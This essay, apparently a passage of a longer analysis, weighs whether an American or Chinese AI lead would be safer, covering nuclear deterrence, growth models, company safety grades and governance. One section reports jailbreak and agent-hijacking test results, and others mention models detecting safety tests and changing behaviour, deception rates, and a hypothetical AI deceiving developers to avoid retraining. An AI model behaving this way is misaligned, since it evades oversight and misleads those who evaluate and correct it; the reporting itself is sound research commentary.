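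Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps and can't be rehearsed under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender can also make a strike harder in many ways, such as adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or smuggling small bombs into the attacker's cities, which missile defences could not stop.

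A strike would have to be nearly perfect because a few surviving weapons can do so much damage. If it destroyed 95 per cent of an arsenal of 500 warheads, 25 would remain. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the same interview, argues that few leaders would accept that risk. It also notes that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world.

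North Korea, Fearon's best example, has 7 per cent of America's population and 2 per cent of China's, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion by either. If economic size matters so little once a country can retaliate, an AI boom would not let the leading country conquer a nuclear rival. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the country that cares more about the stakes may accept a higher risk of nuclear war.

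Fearon's argument applies less well to most countries, which have no nuclear weapons and in some cases depend on an ally's promise to use its own. He also accepts that a country with better AI might take territory that is less vital, and says improved targeting could help China in an attack on Taiwan. So the United States and China might both remain safe from conquest while one of them gained a great deal of power over other countries.

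Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies to the nuclear argument itself, arguing that arsenals survive because destroying them, though physically possible, costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can always overwhelm the defence. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The country with better AI could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space, while its rival still paid the old prices.

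The cost estimate looks optimistic. A tenfold cut would only make the two prices in this example equal. At two space-launch companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, research and administration make up about half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI made both free and changed nothing else, costs would fall two- or threefold, and the interceptor would still cost at least $3 million. A larger cut would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale thinks this is possible, because components can cost far more than their materials. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing may sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

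The leader would also need years to build such systems, which would give a rival time to respond. Pimpale lists possible responses, including a larger arsenal, sabotage of AI projects and a treaty. A rival that feared losing its deterrent might also start a preventive war. But a very rapid advance could leave too little time to adapt, a possibility that Rodriguez's interview also covers. Nuclear deterrence would therefore probably withstand an ordinary lead of a few months, but it is less clear whether it would withstand a large lead lasting a decade.

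### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might gain lasting power without attacking anyone if its economy grew large enough. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the leader in AI could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. The argument depends on growth becoming faster over time. Today, a richer economy can't just buy more workers, but if AI and robots could do all human work, a country could turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth greatly.

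A simple formula shows why acceleration matters. Suppose a country's output at time t is

Y(t) = k / (T − t)

where k is a constant that sets the scale and T is the date at which the formula would give infinite output. No real economy could reach T, but it might follow the curve for a while. The growth rate is 1/(T − t), which is proportional to output, so a larger economy grows faster. A country that follows the same curve one year later has an output of k/(T + 1 − t), and the ratio between leader and follower is 1 + 1/(T − t).

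| Time before T | Leader's annual growth rate | Leader's output relative to follower's | Ratio if both grew steadily at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 100% | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 years | 1,000% | 11 | 1.1 |

The follower is always exactly one year behind. Under steady growth, the percentage gap in wealth between the two stays the same, but under accelerating growth it grows from 10 per cent to elevenfold. By the same formula, if physical limits stopped the leader's growth when it was 11 times as rich as the follower, the follower would reach those limits a year later and the two would be equal again. To make its advantage last, the leader has to use it before the follower catches up.

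One of Davidson's conditions for a country to outgrow the rest of the world is that it, or its trading bloc, produces more than half of world output. The condition applies to blocs because countries trade. The United States produces only about a quarter, and if the countries producing the other three-quarters traded among themselves, they would grow faster than the United States could alone. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

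The United States might also pass 50 per cent of world output alone. Britain's share of world output increased eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson says a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. Because the United States already produces about a quarter of world output, the comparison makes sense only if its output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3. China might pass 50 per cent instead if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up.

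The leader must also be willing to give up some trade. No country makes everything it needs, and the semiconductor industry in particular relies on specialised firms in many countries. Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would still keep its share of world output, and the loss might last only a short time if its economy was doubling every year or faster. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

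The hardest condition for lasting power is preventing other countries from copying the leader's technology. China and Japan grew quickly in the 20th century partly because they could adopt technologies that others had invented. AI could spread technology even faster. An American company might sell advice from its AI to a German manufacturer, which would use its existing factories and workers to make advanced robots. American companies would compete with one another to sell such advice, and many of the physical products of American AI would then come from other countries. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable deals, against the interests of its own firms and allies.

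Davidson therefore tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology spreading. Most likely, an American-led bloc would make this effort by extending its export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try. Members of a bloc might worry about the precedent, because if 51 people in a group of 100 outgrew the other 49, the 51 could later split in the same way. A shared ideology or a strong government could hold the bloc together.

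A country might make a temporary advantage permanent by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that took most of the solar system's resources while far ahead could keep its position after others caught up in technology. It is uncertain whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources. Nuclear deterrence would still be an obstacle at first, though a country with nearly all the world's industry, much of it in space, might eventually have little to fear from a retaliatory strike.

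Davidson also thinks it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. If it acquired $1 trillion of factories and robots that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. But he expects physical capital to take about a year to double just after AGI, so the company would have to improve its technology very quickly before its competitors caught up or its government intervened.

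### A simulation of lasting leads

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, models when an early lead in AGI would last. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself so strongly that the follower cannot restore the balance. The model has two blocs and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and the hardware available to run it. These gaps, along with a gap in ordinary capital, determine how much richer the leader is.

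The simplest version, with plentiful hardware and after any initial head start has ended, has two equations:

Change in technology gap = λₓ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

Change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ_z × deployment gap

Deployment means the use of AI in the economy. λₓ describes how the technology gap affects its own growth. It is negative when copying erodes the lead (at −0.14, the lead halves in about five years) and positive when better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen the lead. λ_z describes how the deployment gap affects its own growth and is always negative. β measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use.

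A lead grows if research is self-accelerating, meaning that λₓ is positive. It can also grow when λₓ is negative, provided that β × ρ is greater than λₓ × λ_z. For example, if λₓ and λ_z are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9, then β × ρ is 0.81 and λₓ × λ_z is 0.04, so the lead grows. When hardware is scarce, a richer leader may instead extend its lead by spending a larger share of its income on data centres, which lets it use and improve its AI faster.

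Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The gap between leader and follower tended to close in about a fifth of them. The leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower in 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded. In the remaining runs the gap was still widening after 20 years, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

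A companion article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, concludes that decisive outcomes "do not require exceptional assumptions". This is too strong, because the result depends heavily on the range chosen for λₓ, which is positive when research accelerates itself. A positive value always makes the lead grow in this model. The simulations drew λₓ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62 per cent of runs. Of the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had a positive λₓ. These figures imply that the chance of a hundredfold gap was about 78 per cent when λₓ was positive and only about 5 per cent when it wasn't. The result therefore mostly reflects assumptions about whether AI research will accelerate itself and how much of the gain the leader can keep.

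The results are more useful for comparing leads of different lengths. Extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap by 16 to 20 percentage points, but it barely changed how often the gap closed. In the companion article, the median time to reach a hundredfold gap is 10 years when research accelerates itself and about 14.5 years when it doesn't. Some runs with self-accelerating research took as little as three years.

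The follower could sometimes stop the leader from pulling far ahead. Sytsma tested a strong programme to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, starting once the leader was five times as rich. The programme prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-accelerating research, but in only 12 per cent with it. Acting earlier usually worked better.

The model leaves out alliances, war and loss of control, and it assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. It measures income, which may not translate into power over a nuclear-armed rival. It also keeps the strength of copying fixed for 20 years, though a follower that was far behind would have more to copy. Sytsma notes that if the model allowed for this, the gap could become very large but stay finite instead of growing forever.

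### Theft, copying and use

Rivals may be able to copy the AI itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of cybersecurity on which only the highest level would stop the most determined attacks by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A rival could also train its own model on a better model's answers, known as distillation, without breaking into anything. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to race, also warned that China could steal an AI able to do AI research and use it to rapidly accelerate its own AI progress. Better security, perhaps with AI's help, might eventually prevent this, but until then a large lead in model quality looks fragile.

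A stolen model still needs chips to run on. AI Futures Project's estimate of each country's chips implies that China could run only about a fifth as many copies of the same model as the United States. Theft would therefore give China a model of equal quality but far fewer copies of it, which would matter a great deal if millions of AI researchers and engineers were doing the work. The companion article to the RAND study similarly argues that the efficiency of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that seemed to match American ones in January 2025, narrowed the gap in capability but did not give China more data centres.

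Quantity could also favour China, because a country has to use AI widely to gain much power from it. Prasad and Welch note in *AI Race* that Germany and Japan had some of the best weapons early in the Second World War but lost to countries with far more industry. Research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, suggests that general-purpose technologies seldom produce rapid military dominance. Military strength depends on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and a country whose AI designs a better drone still needs factories to build it. Fearon similarly expects the largest military gains to go to whichever country reorganises its defence industry best, which may depend more on its government and society than on its AI.

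The United States could invent transformative AI first and still end up with less power than China if China copied the technology and used its lead in factory robots to put it to work faster. Any estimate of the likely outcomes of an American lead should therefore include some chance of Chinese dominance, and the same applies in reverse.

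## Which country would be more likely to keep control of its AI?

The survival term mostly reflects competence. To keep control of a very capable AI, researchers have to know how to give it the aims they intend, or at least how to make it accept correction. The company building it has to apply that knowledge even when doing so takes more time and money. If the AI still turns out badly, somebody has to notice and report it early enough to a person who can shut it down. The 2024 simulation assigned China twice the risk it assigned the United States because control seemed to get less attention in China. Newer evidence mostly points the same way, though much of it measures something other than control.

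### Research and company practice

Most research on controlling advanced AI has come from Western countries. In the comments on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one reader asked whether China had any equivalent of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or of the British and American government testing institutes. The reader suspected that much of China's "AI safety research" aimed to make chatbots invent fewer facts and avoid politically awkward remarks. Another reader pointed to a survey of Chinese work showing that discussion there sometimes extended to human extinction, though far less prominently than in the United States.

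That exchange took place in April 2025, and the Chinese field has grown since. Chinese researchers now test models for strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updated one such assessment in February. China also has a counterpart to the Western institutes, CnAISDA. But a June study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not seem set up to test frontier models. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, does more of the testing, and added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

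American companies publish more about how they would handle a dangerous model. A frontier safety framework describes the tests a developer will run and the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, found in July that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published one. However, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered very similar to those made by developers elsewhere.

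A safety framework only helps if the company follows it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

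Even so, a weakened public promise is probably better than none. When an American company rewrites its framework, outsiders can compare the two versions and complain. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether it had internal rules or has relaxed them.

### What the jailbreak tests measure

To support its case for an American lead, Anthropic says that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results and none had disclosed evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. But a lab could run such tests without publishing the results, so these figures are better evidence that the labs are secretive than that they are careless.

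The other figure concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American models. The figure comes originally from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), in which CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, but AI agents built on it were still on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task.

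The Commerce Secretary used these results to declare that "American AI dominates", but FAR.AI, a research group outside the government, found the same weakness in a newer model. In *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, yet low-skilled attackers got past its safeguards 98 to 100 per cent of the time. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked without changes.

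Z.ai has done better than DeepSeek. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against the model, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests even under a jailbreak. However, it never refused to help with ten tasks that involved building working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. In August, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The comparison of 94 with 8 per cent therefore seems fair to DeepSeek but exaggerates the gap between the two countries' labs as a whole.

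These tests measure how well a model resists misuse by refusing to help users who want to do harm. They do not show whether the model shares its developers' aims, which matters more for loss of control. A model could refuse every question about nerve agents and still deceive its developers to avoid being retrained. A model that answered all of them would be dangerous, but it might just do whatever anyone asks and have no aims of its own. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tests models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

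Misuse tests still provide some indirect evidence, because a company that leaves a known jailbreak open from one model to the next is probably not working very hard on subtler problems either. Hijacking tests are somewhat more relevant to control, because a hijacked agent abandons the task its user gave it. But the agent is then obeying another human, so even these tests provide little evidence about what a much more capable model would do on its own initiative.

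Tests of a model's own aims are hard to interpret. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, placed several Chinese models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that some of them recognised the tests and adjusted their behaviour, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent for test awareness. American models recognise tests too, so a good result for a model from either country may mean that it is safe or that it behaves well when it detects a test.

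Another worry is that Chinese censorship trains models to lie, which could make them better at deceiving their developers. There is little evidence of this so far. In one comparison of open models, Z.ai's GLM-5 had a deception rate of 14.5 per cent, while two from OpenAI had rates of 47 and 59 per cent. In a hidden-role game played by older models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o deceived more skilfully than any of the Chinese models. None of these models now leads in either country, but the results give no reason to rate the Chinese risk higher because of censorship.

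### Differences between companies

US companies differ more from one another than the two countries do on average. Seven experts graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's index from F (0) to A+ (4.3), using evidence on 37 indicators. The table omits Mistral, the only European company.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
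| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | D | C− |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D− |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one grade point. The best and worst American companies are two points apart, and xAI scores below two of the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

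The models' test results vary in a similar way. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that in Concordia AI's tests, the GPT and Claude models stayed at low risk over a year, while loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models became riskier and then safer on several kinds of misuse. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) also found that resistance to jailbreaks varied substantially between providers, and that several frontier models failed to meet a minimal standard.

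A country's risk therefore depends on which of its companies gets there first:

Country's risk = Σ (chance that a company is first in that country) × (that company's risk)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful American company has a 6 per cent risk of losing control of its AI, a careless one has a 25 per cent risk, and the leading Chinese company has a 15 per cent risk. If the careful company has a 90 per cent chance of being the American leader, the American risk is about 8 per cent. If its chance is 50 per cent, the American risk is 15.5 per cent, slightly worse than the Chinese one. An American lead is safer only if that chance is more than about 53 per cent.

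For now, this consideration favours the United States. The companies with the three best American models also have the three highest safety grades, which average 2.3. Moonshot, which makes China's strongest model, isn't in the index. But the highest grade any company received for existential safety, which includes its strategy for controlling very advanced AI, was a D+.

The index probably understates what some companies do, because it relies on public material and a survey that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer. Nobody knows how a grade translates into a probability of catastrophe. If a C+ company and an F company would both fail to control a superintelligence, the difference in their grades doesn't affect the chance of survival.

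### Would the Communist Party tolerate a rival?

One argument that China would be more likely to keep control of its AI is that the Communist Party fears losing power. In a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the political scientist Victor Shih said that Chinese leaders are very afraid that someone, even inside the party, will use AI to usurp it. He cited Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said at Davos that China should not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are. Shih expects the party to place people in government agencies and companies with instructions to stop an AI if necessary. He is almost certain that somebody at DeepSeek can already shut its AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has such people.

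A June 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong built on this argument and concluded that the more someone dislikes the party's obsession with control, the more they should trust it to stop a rogue AI. It also argued that Beijing is willing to slow AI down for other reasons. China turned away Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale, and it publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI.

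These examples show that the party has priorities other than AI progress, but not that it would recognise a dangerous model. It may be refusing foreign chips only to build up a domestic chip industry and compete for longer, and the court rulings concern jobs. When Patel asked what would make officials pull the plug, Shih gave the example of an AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. Officials looking for subversive content might not notice an AI that praised the party while secretly gaining access to its data centres.

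The party might also come to depend on AI that it has reason to fear. If a model ran the party's surveillance and identified disloyal officials, switching it off could put the party's power at risk. Shih also expects the leadership to spend heavily on developing AI and to give DeepSeek as much help as it can.

Open-weight models pose an even simpler problem. Someone at DeepSeek may be able to shut down its servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in July 2026, which suggests that the Communist Party does not yet see these models as a threat to its rule. If that changes, the party will probably stop the release of the strongest models, but it may be too late to control those already in circulation.

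Shih's argument is strongest for the period when an AI is capable enough to alarm officials but not to resist them. The LessWrong essay accepts that nobody could stop a sufficiently capable rogue AI. American presidents and chief executives would not want an AI to overthrow them either, so the advantage Shih describes is that the party is always looking for threats and already has people in place to deal with them.

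Official concern in China seems to be growing. According to AI Safety in China, a state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. But in July 2026, Xi mentioned loss of control of AI in a speech, apparently for the first time. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies cautioned that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She was unsure whether China's leaders shared the worries of Western safety researchers. After meeting a Politburo member, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reportedly thought China was more likely than the United States to act on the danger of an AI takeover.

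### What the two governments can stop

China regulates AI more readily than the United States, but its binding rules mostly cover what AI services do to their users. For example, a rule on AI companions bans virtual partners and family members for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. AI Safety in China also reports that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new duties. Still, the Future of Life Institute judged in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that, on some indicators, regulation gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western companies had.

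China has relied on guidance to address loss of control. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025, pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures and calls for a system of safety assessments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the science behind these assessments was immature in China and everywhere else. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the original framework as a "toolbox", not a new law. A third version followed in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

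The US government has intervened in AI companies more forcefully than its reputation suggests. In June 2026, days after Anthropic publicly released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, using export-control powers and citing national security. The department later placed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model. The LessWrong essay, written shortly before the Fable 5 order, assumed that the government would be reluctant to interfere with private companies until there was a public outcry.

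But the American government seemed to be improvising. Two weeks after Fable 5's release, officials were still debating how to release it and its sister model Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The article also described infighting in Washington and widespread confusion about how to measure AI risk. Law has had a steadier effect on companies' written safety policies, and several companies published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

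Both governments have mostly acted when a model reaches the public. This may be too late, because a company could lose control of an AI months earlier, while using it internally to do research. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely. China probably has an advantage because the party could order an inspection of a company's data centre without fighting the company in court, though this would help only if officials knew when to order one.

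### Would bad news reach the top?

Information about failures spreads more easily in the United States than in China. Employees can talk to journalists, and courts and elected politicians can force companies to answer questions. In the LessWrong discussion of American and Chinese AGI, one reader argued that the world would be less likely to learn about reckless decisions or early accidents in China, and cited the suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Another replied that top labs publish little in either country. That is a fair point about technical details, but a leak to an American newspaper can still alert the government to something a company wanted to keep from it.

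Companies in both countries could treat whistleblowers better. The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Meta had a reasonable written policy but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a former employee may say about the company.

CAICT, which tests Chinese AI models, has found serious safety and security risks in them, but most of its published results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. One round covered 15 models from three companies. Anonymity may encourage companies to take part, and the government may know which models failed. But customers, foreign researchers and rival developers can't put pressure on a company without knowing that its model failed.

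Shih himself gives a reason to doubt that warnings would reach China's leaders. He says some officials rise because they depend on Xi, perhaps even because they are not very good at their jobs. He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of finance, was known for a huge property bubble in Tianjin that left the city with rows of empty office towers. An official who wants promotion has little reason to report that a national champion's best model is untrustworthy, especially if the leadership wants to catch up with the United States.

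The LessWrong essay raises the same problem and compares it to Chernobyl. According to the essay, a worried engineer in China would have to report concerns to officials rather than go public, because the state has punished people who publicly revealed real problems. This could work quickly if the party wanted to hear the warning, but if the first official suppressed it, the engineer would have few other ways to raise it.

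A simple calculation shows how weak reporting can cancel out a greater willingness to act:

Chance of stopping a dangerous AI = chance that someone notices × chance that the warning gets through × chance that leaders act on it

To use invented numbers, suppose someone notices the danger 60 per cent of the time in either country. In the United States, 80 per cent of warnings reach leaders, who act on half of those, so they stop the AI 24 per cent of the time. In China, only 40 per cent of warnings reach leaders, who act on 90 per cent of those, so they stop it about 22 per cent of the time. Shih could therefore be right about the party's determination without China being safer overall, though China would do better than the United States if more than about 44 per cent of its warnings got through.

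### Spare time and the number of projects

A longer American lead would let US developers be more cautious. Three months of extra safety work would use up a third of a nine-month lead but three-quarters of a four-month one. Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs are level or close behind, companies will feel pressure to skip precautions and governments will hesitate to require them.

However, a company that is months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its American competitors, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models with similar scores. If it stopped for three months, another American company would probably overtake it. In mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all supported the option of slowing down or pausing, but only if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, did the same under rules that everyone could verify. None committed to doing so first.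 The US government could use the country's lead to work on safety by making all American companies slow down together.

China's AI developers currently compete with one another, as American ones do. Either country could end this domestic rivalry by creating a single state project. But that project would have no domestic competitor whose researchers might expose its mistakes, and a government that had staked its prestige on success might be slow to admit failure.

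Having fewer projects could still reduce the risk a lot, because one failure may be enough for a catastrophe. If three companies each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. A single project with a 10 per cent risk would be safer than the three together, even though it would be twice as dangerous as any one of them. But if the three companies used the same methods and would fail for the same reasons, their combined risk would be closer to 5 per cent, and the single project would have to be about as careful as each of them to match it.

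## What would each government do with AI that obeyed it?

Suppose researchers solve the control problem, so that an advanced AI does whatever its owners tell it to, and today's governments stay in power with their present aims. The value term then depends mostly on what those governments would do with the AI.

Much of the debate is about how each government treats its own citizens, but roughly 79 per cent of the world's people live in neither country. The invented scores below, which rate how well each group would live from 0 to 1, show why this matters.

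| Group | Share of world population | Score if the US leads | Score if China leads | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 4% | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.016 |
| Chinese | 17% | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.017 |
| Everyone else | 79% | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.079 |

The American lead is better by 0.078, and almost all of that comes from the third row. If everyone else would live equally well under either leader, the result would be close to a tie, even though Americans would have a lot at stake.

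### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic gives two main reasons for wanting democracies to lead. The first is that dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression. If one officer can keep track of 100 people, watching all 1.4 billion people in China takes 14 million officers. They all need paying, and any of them might take a bribe, warn a friend or refuse to shoot. Obedient AI could do the same work with far fewer people and would never refuse.

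This argument applies to democracies too, because American presidents also depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse an unlawful order. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* suggests this safeguard might be lost if military leaders argue that nobody wants a weapon that makes its own decisions, and so insist on AI that is loyal to them even when it ought to disobey. But the United States would still have courts, elections and a free press, at least at first. In China, the need for cooperation from officials and police is one of the few limits on the party's power, so losing it would probably matter more there.

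Anthropic's second reason is that the leading country will shape the rules by which everyone else develops and uses AI. The paper doesn't explain in much detail how. Perhaps countries that bought AI from the leader would have to accept its terms, for example on what their police could do with it, or lose access. But the country with the best model might not have the most customers. Anthropic warns that China could gain an advantage by selling cheap, subsidised AI around the world even if its models were slightly worse.

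There is strong evidence that the party already uses AI for repression. In Xinjiang, security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance to control Uyghurs and other ethnic minorities. Anthropic objects to this, as do many others, and the UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's treatment of these minorities might amount to crimes against humanity. The party also uses AI to censor speech, and DeepSeek's chatbot avoids questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Anthropic also says that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere to suppress dissent. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how much more repressive the technology made those governments.

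None of this required the world's best AI. China built its surveillance system in Xinjiang years before today's models existed, and an American lead of four to nine months would delay a better version by only about that long. People in China will therefore probably face AI-aided repression whichever country is first, unless the United States uses its lead to deny the party such AI permanently or to change how China is governed. So repression inside China adds less to the difference between a Chinese lead and an American one than one might expect from its severity. Anthropic's case is stronger for people outside China, whom the party might be able to control only if it led.

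### The American record

Critics of the United States in the LessWrong debate cite its surveillance of its own citizens and allied leaders, the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay and the deaths caused by its wars. The US government has also imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court and on Francesca Albanese, a UN investigator. Sanctions work because banks enforce them. Obedient AI could automate that enforcement and extend it to anyone whose actions or opinions the government disliked, including people who have no vote in American elections.

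These examples are a good reason not to assume that the US government is benevolent, but they don't show that the two governments are equally bad. One commenter, who is critical of both, thinks the police state in Xinjiang is worse than anything the United States has done to its own people. That claim is hard to defend for all of American history, which includes slavery and the killing of Native Americans, but it seems right about the present. But the worst recent American abuses have mostly affected foreigners, who count as much as citizens in an impartial calculation.

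The clearest evidence of what the US government wants from obedient AI is its 2026 dispute with Anthropic. The company did not object to military work in general. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that AI should help to defend democracies and defeat their "autocratic adversaries", and that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

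Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The German broadcaster DW reported that military officials threatened to use a Cold War law to force the company to comply. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

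The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising its views, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation the Pentagon had made under a second law. The majority took seriously the Pentagon's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to.

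The Pentagon's demand shows that the government would not accept limits set by a supplier and was willing to do a company serious harm for insisting on them, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance. A government that can turn to another supplier has little reason to accept any one company's conditions. But Anthropic refused in public, sued the government and won one of its two cases. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to the People's Liberation Army.

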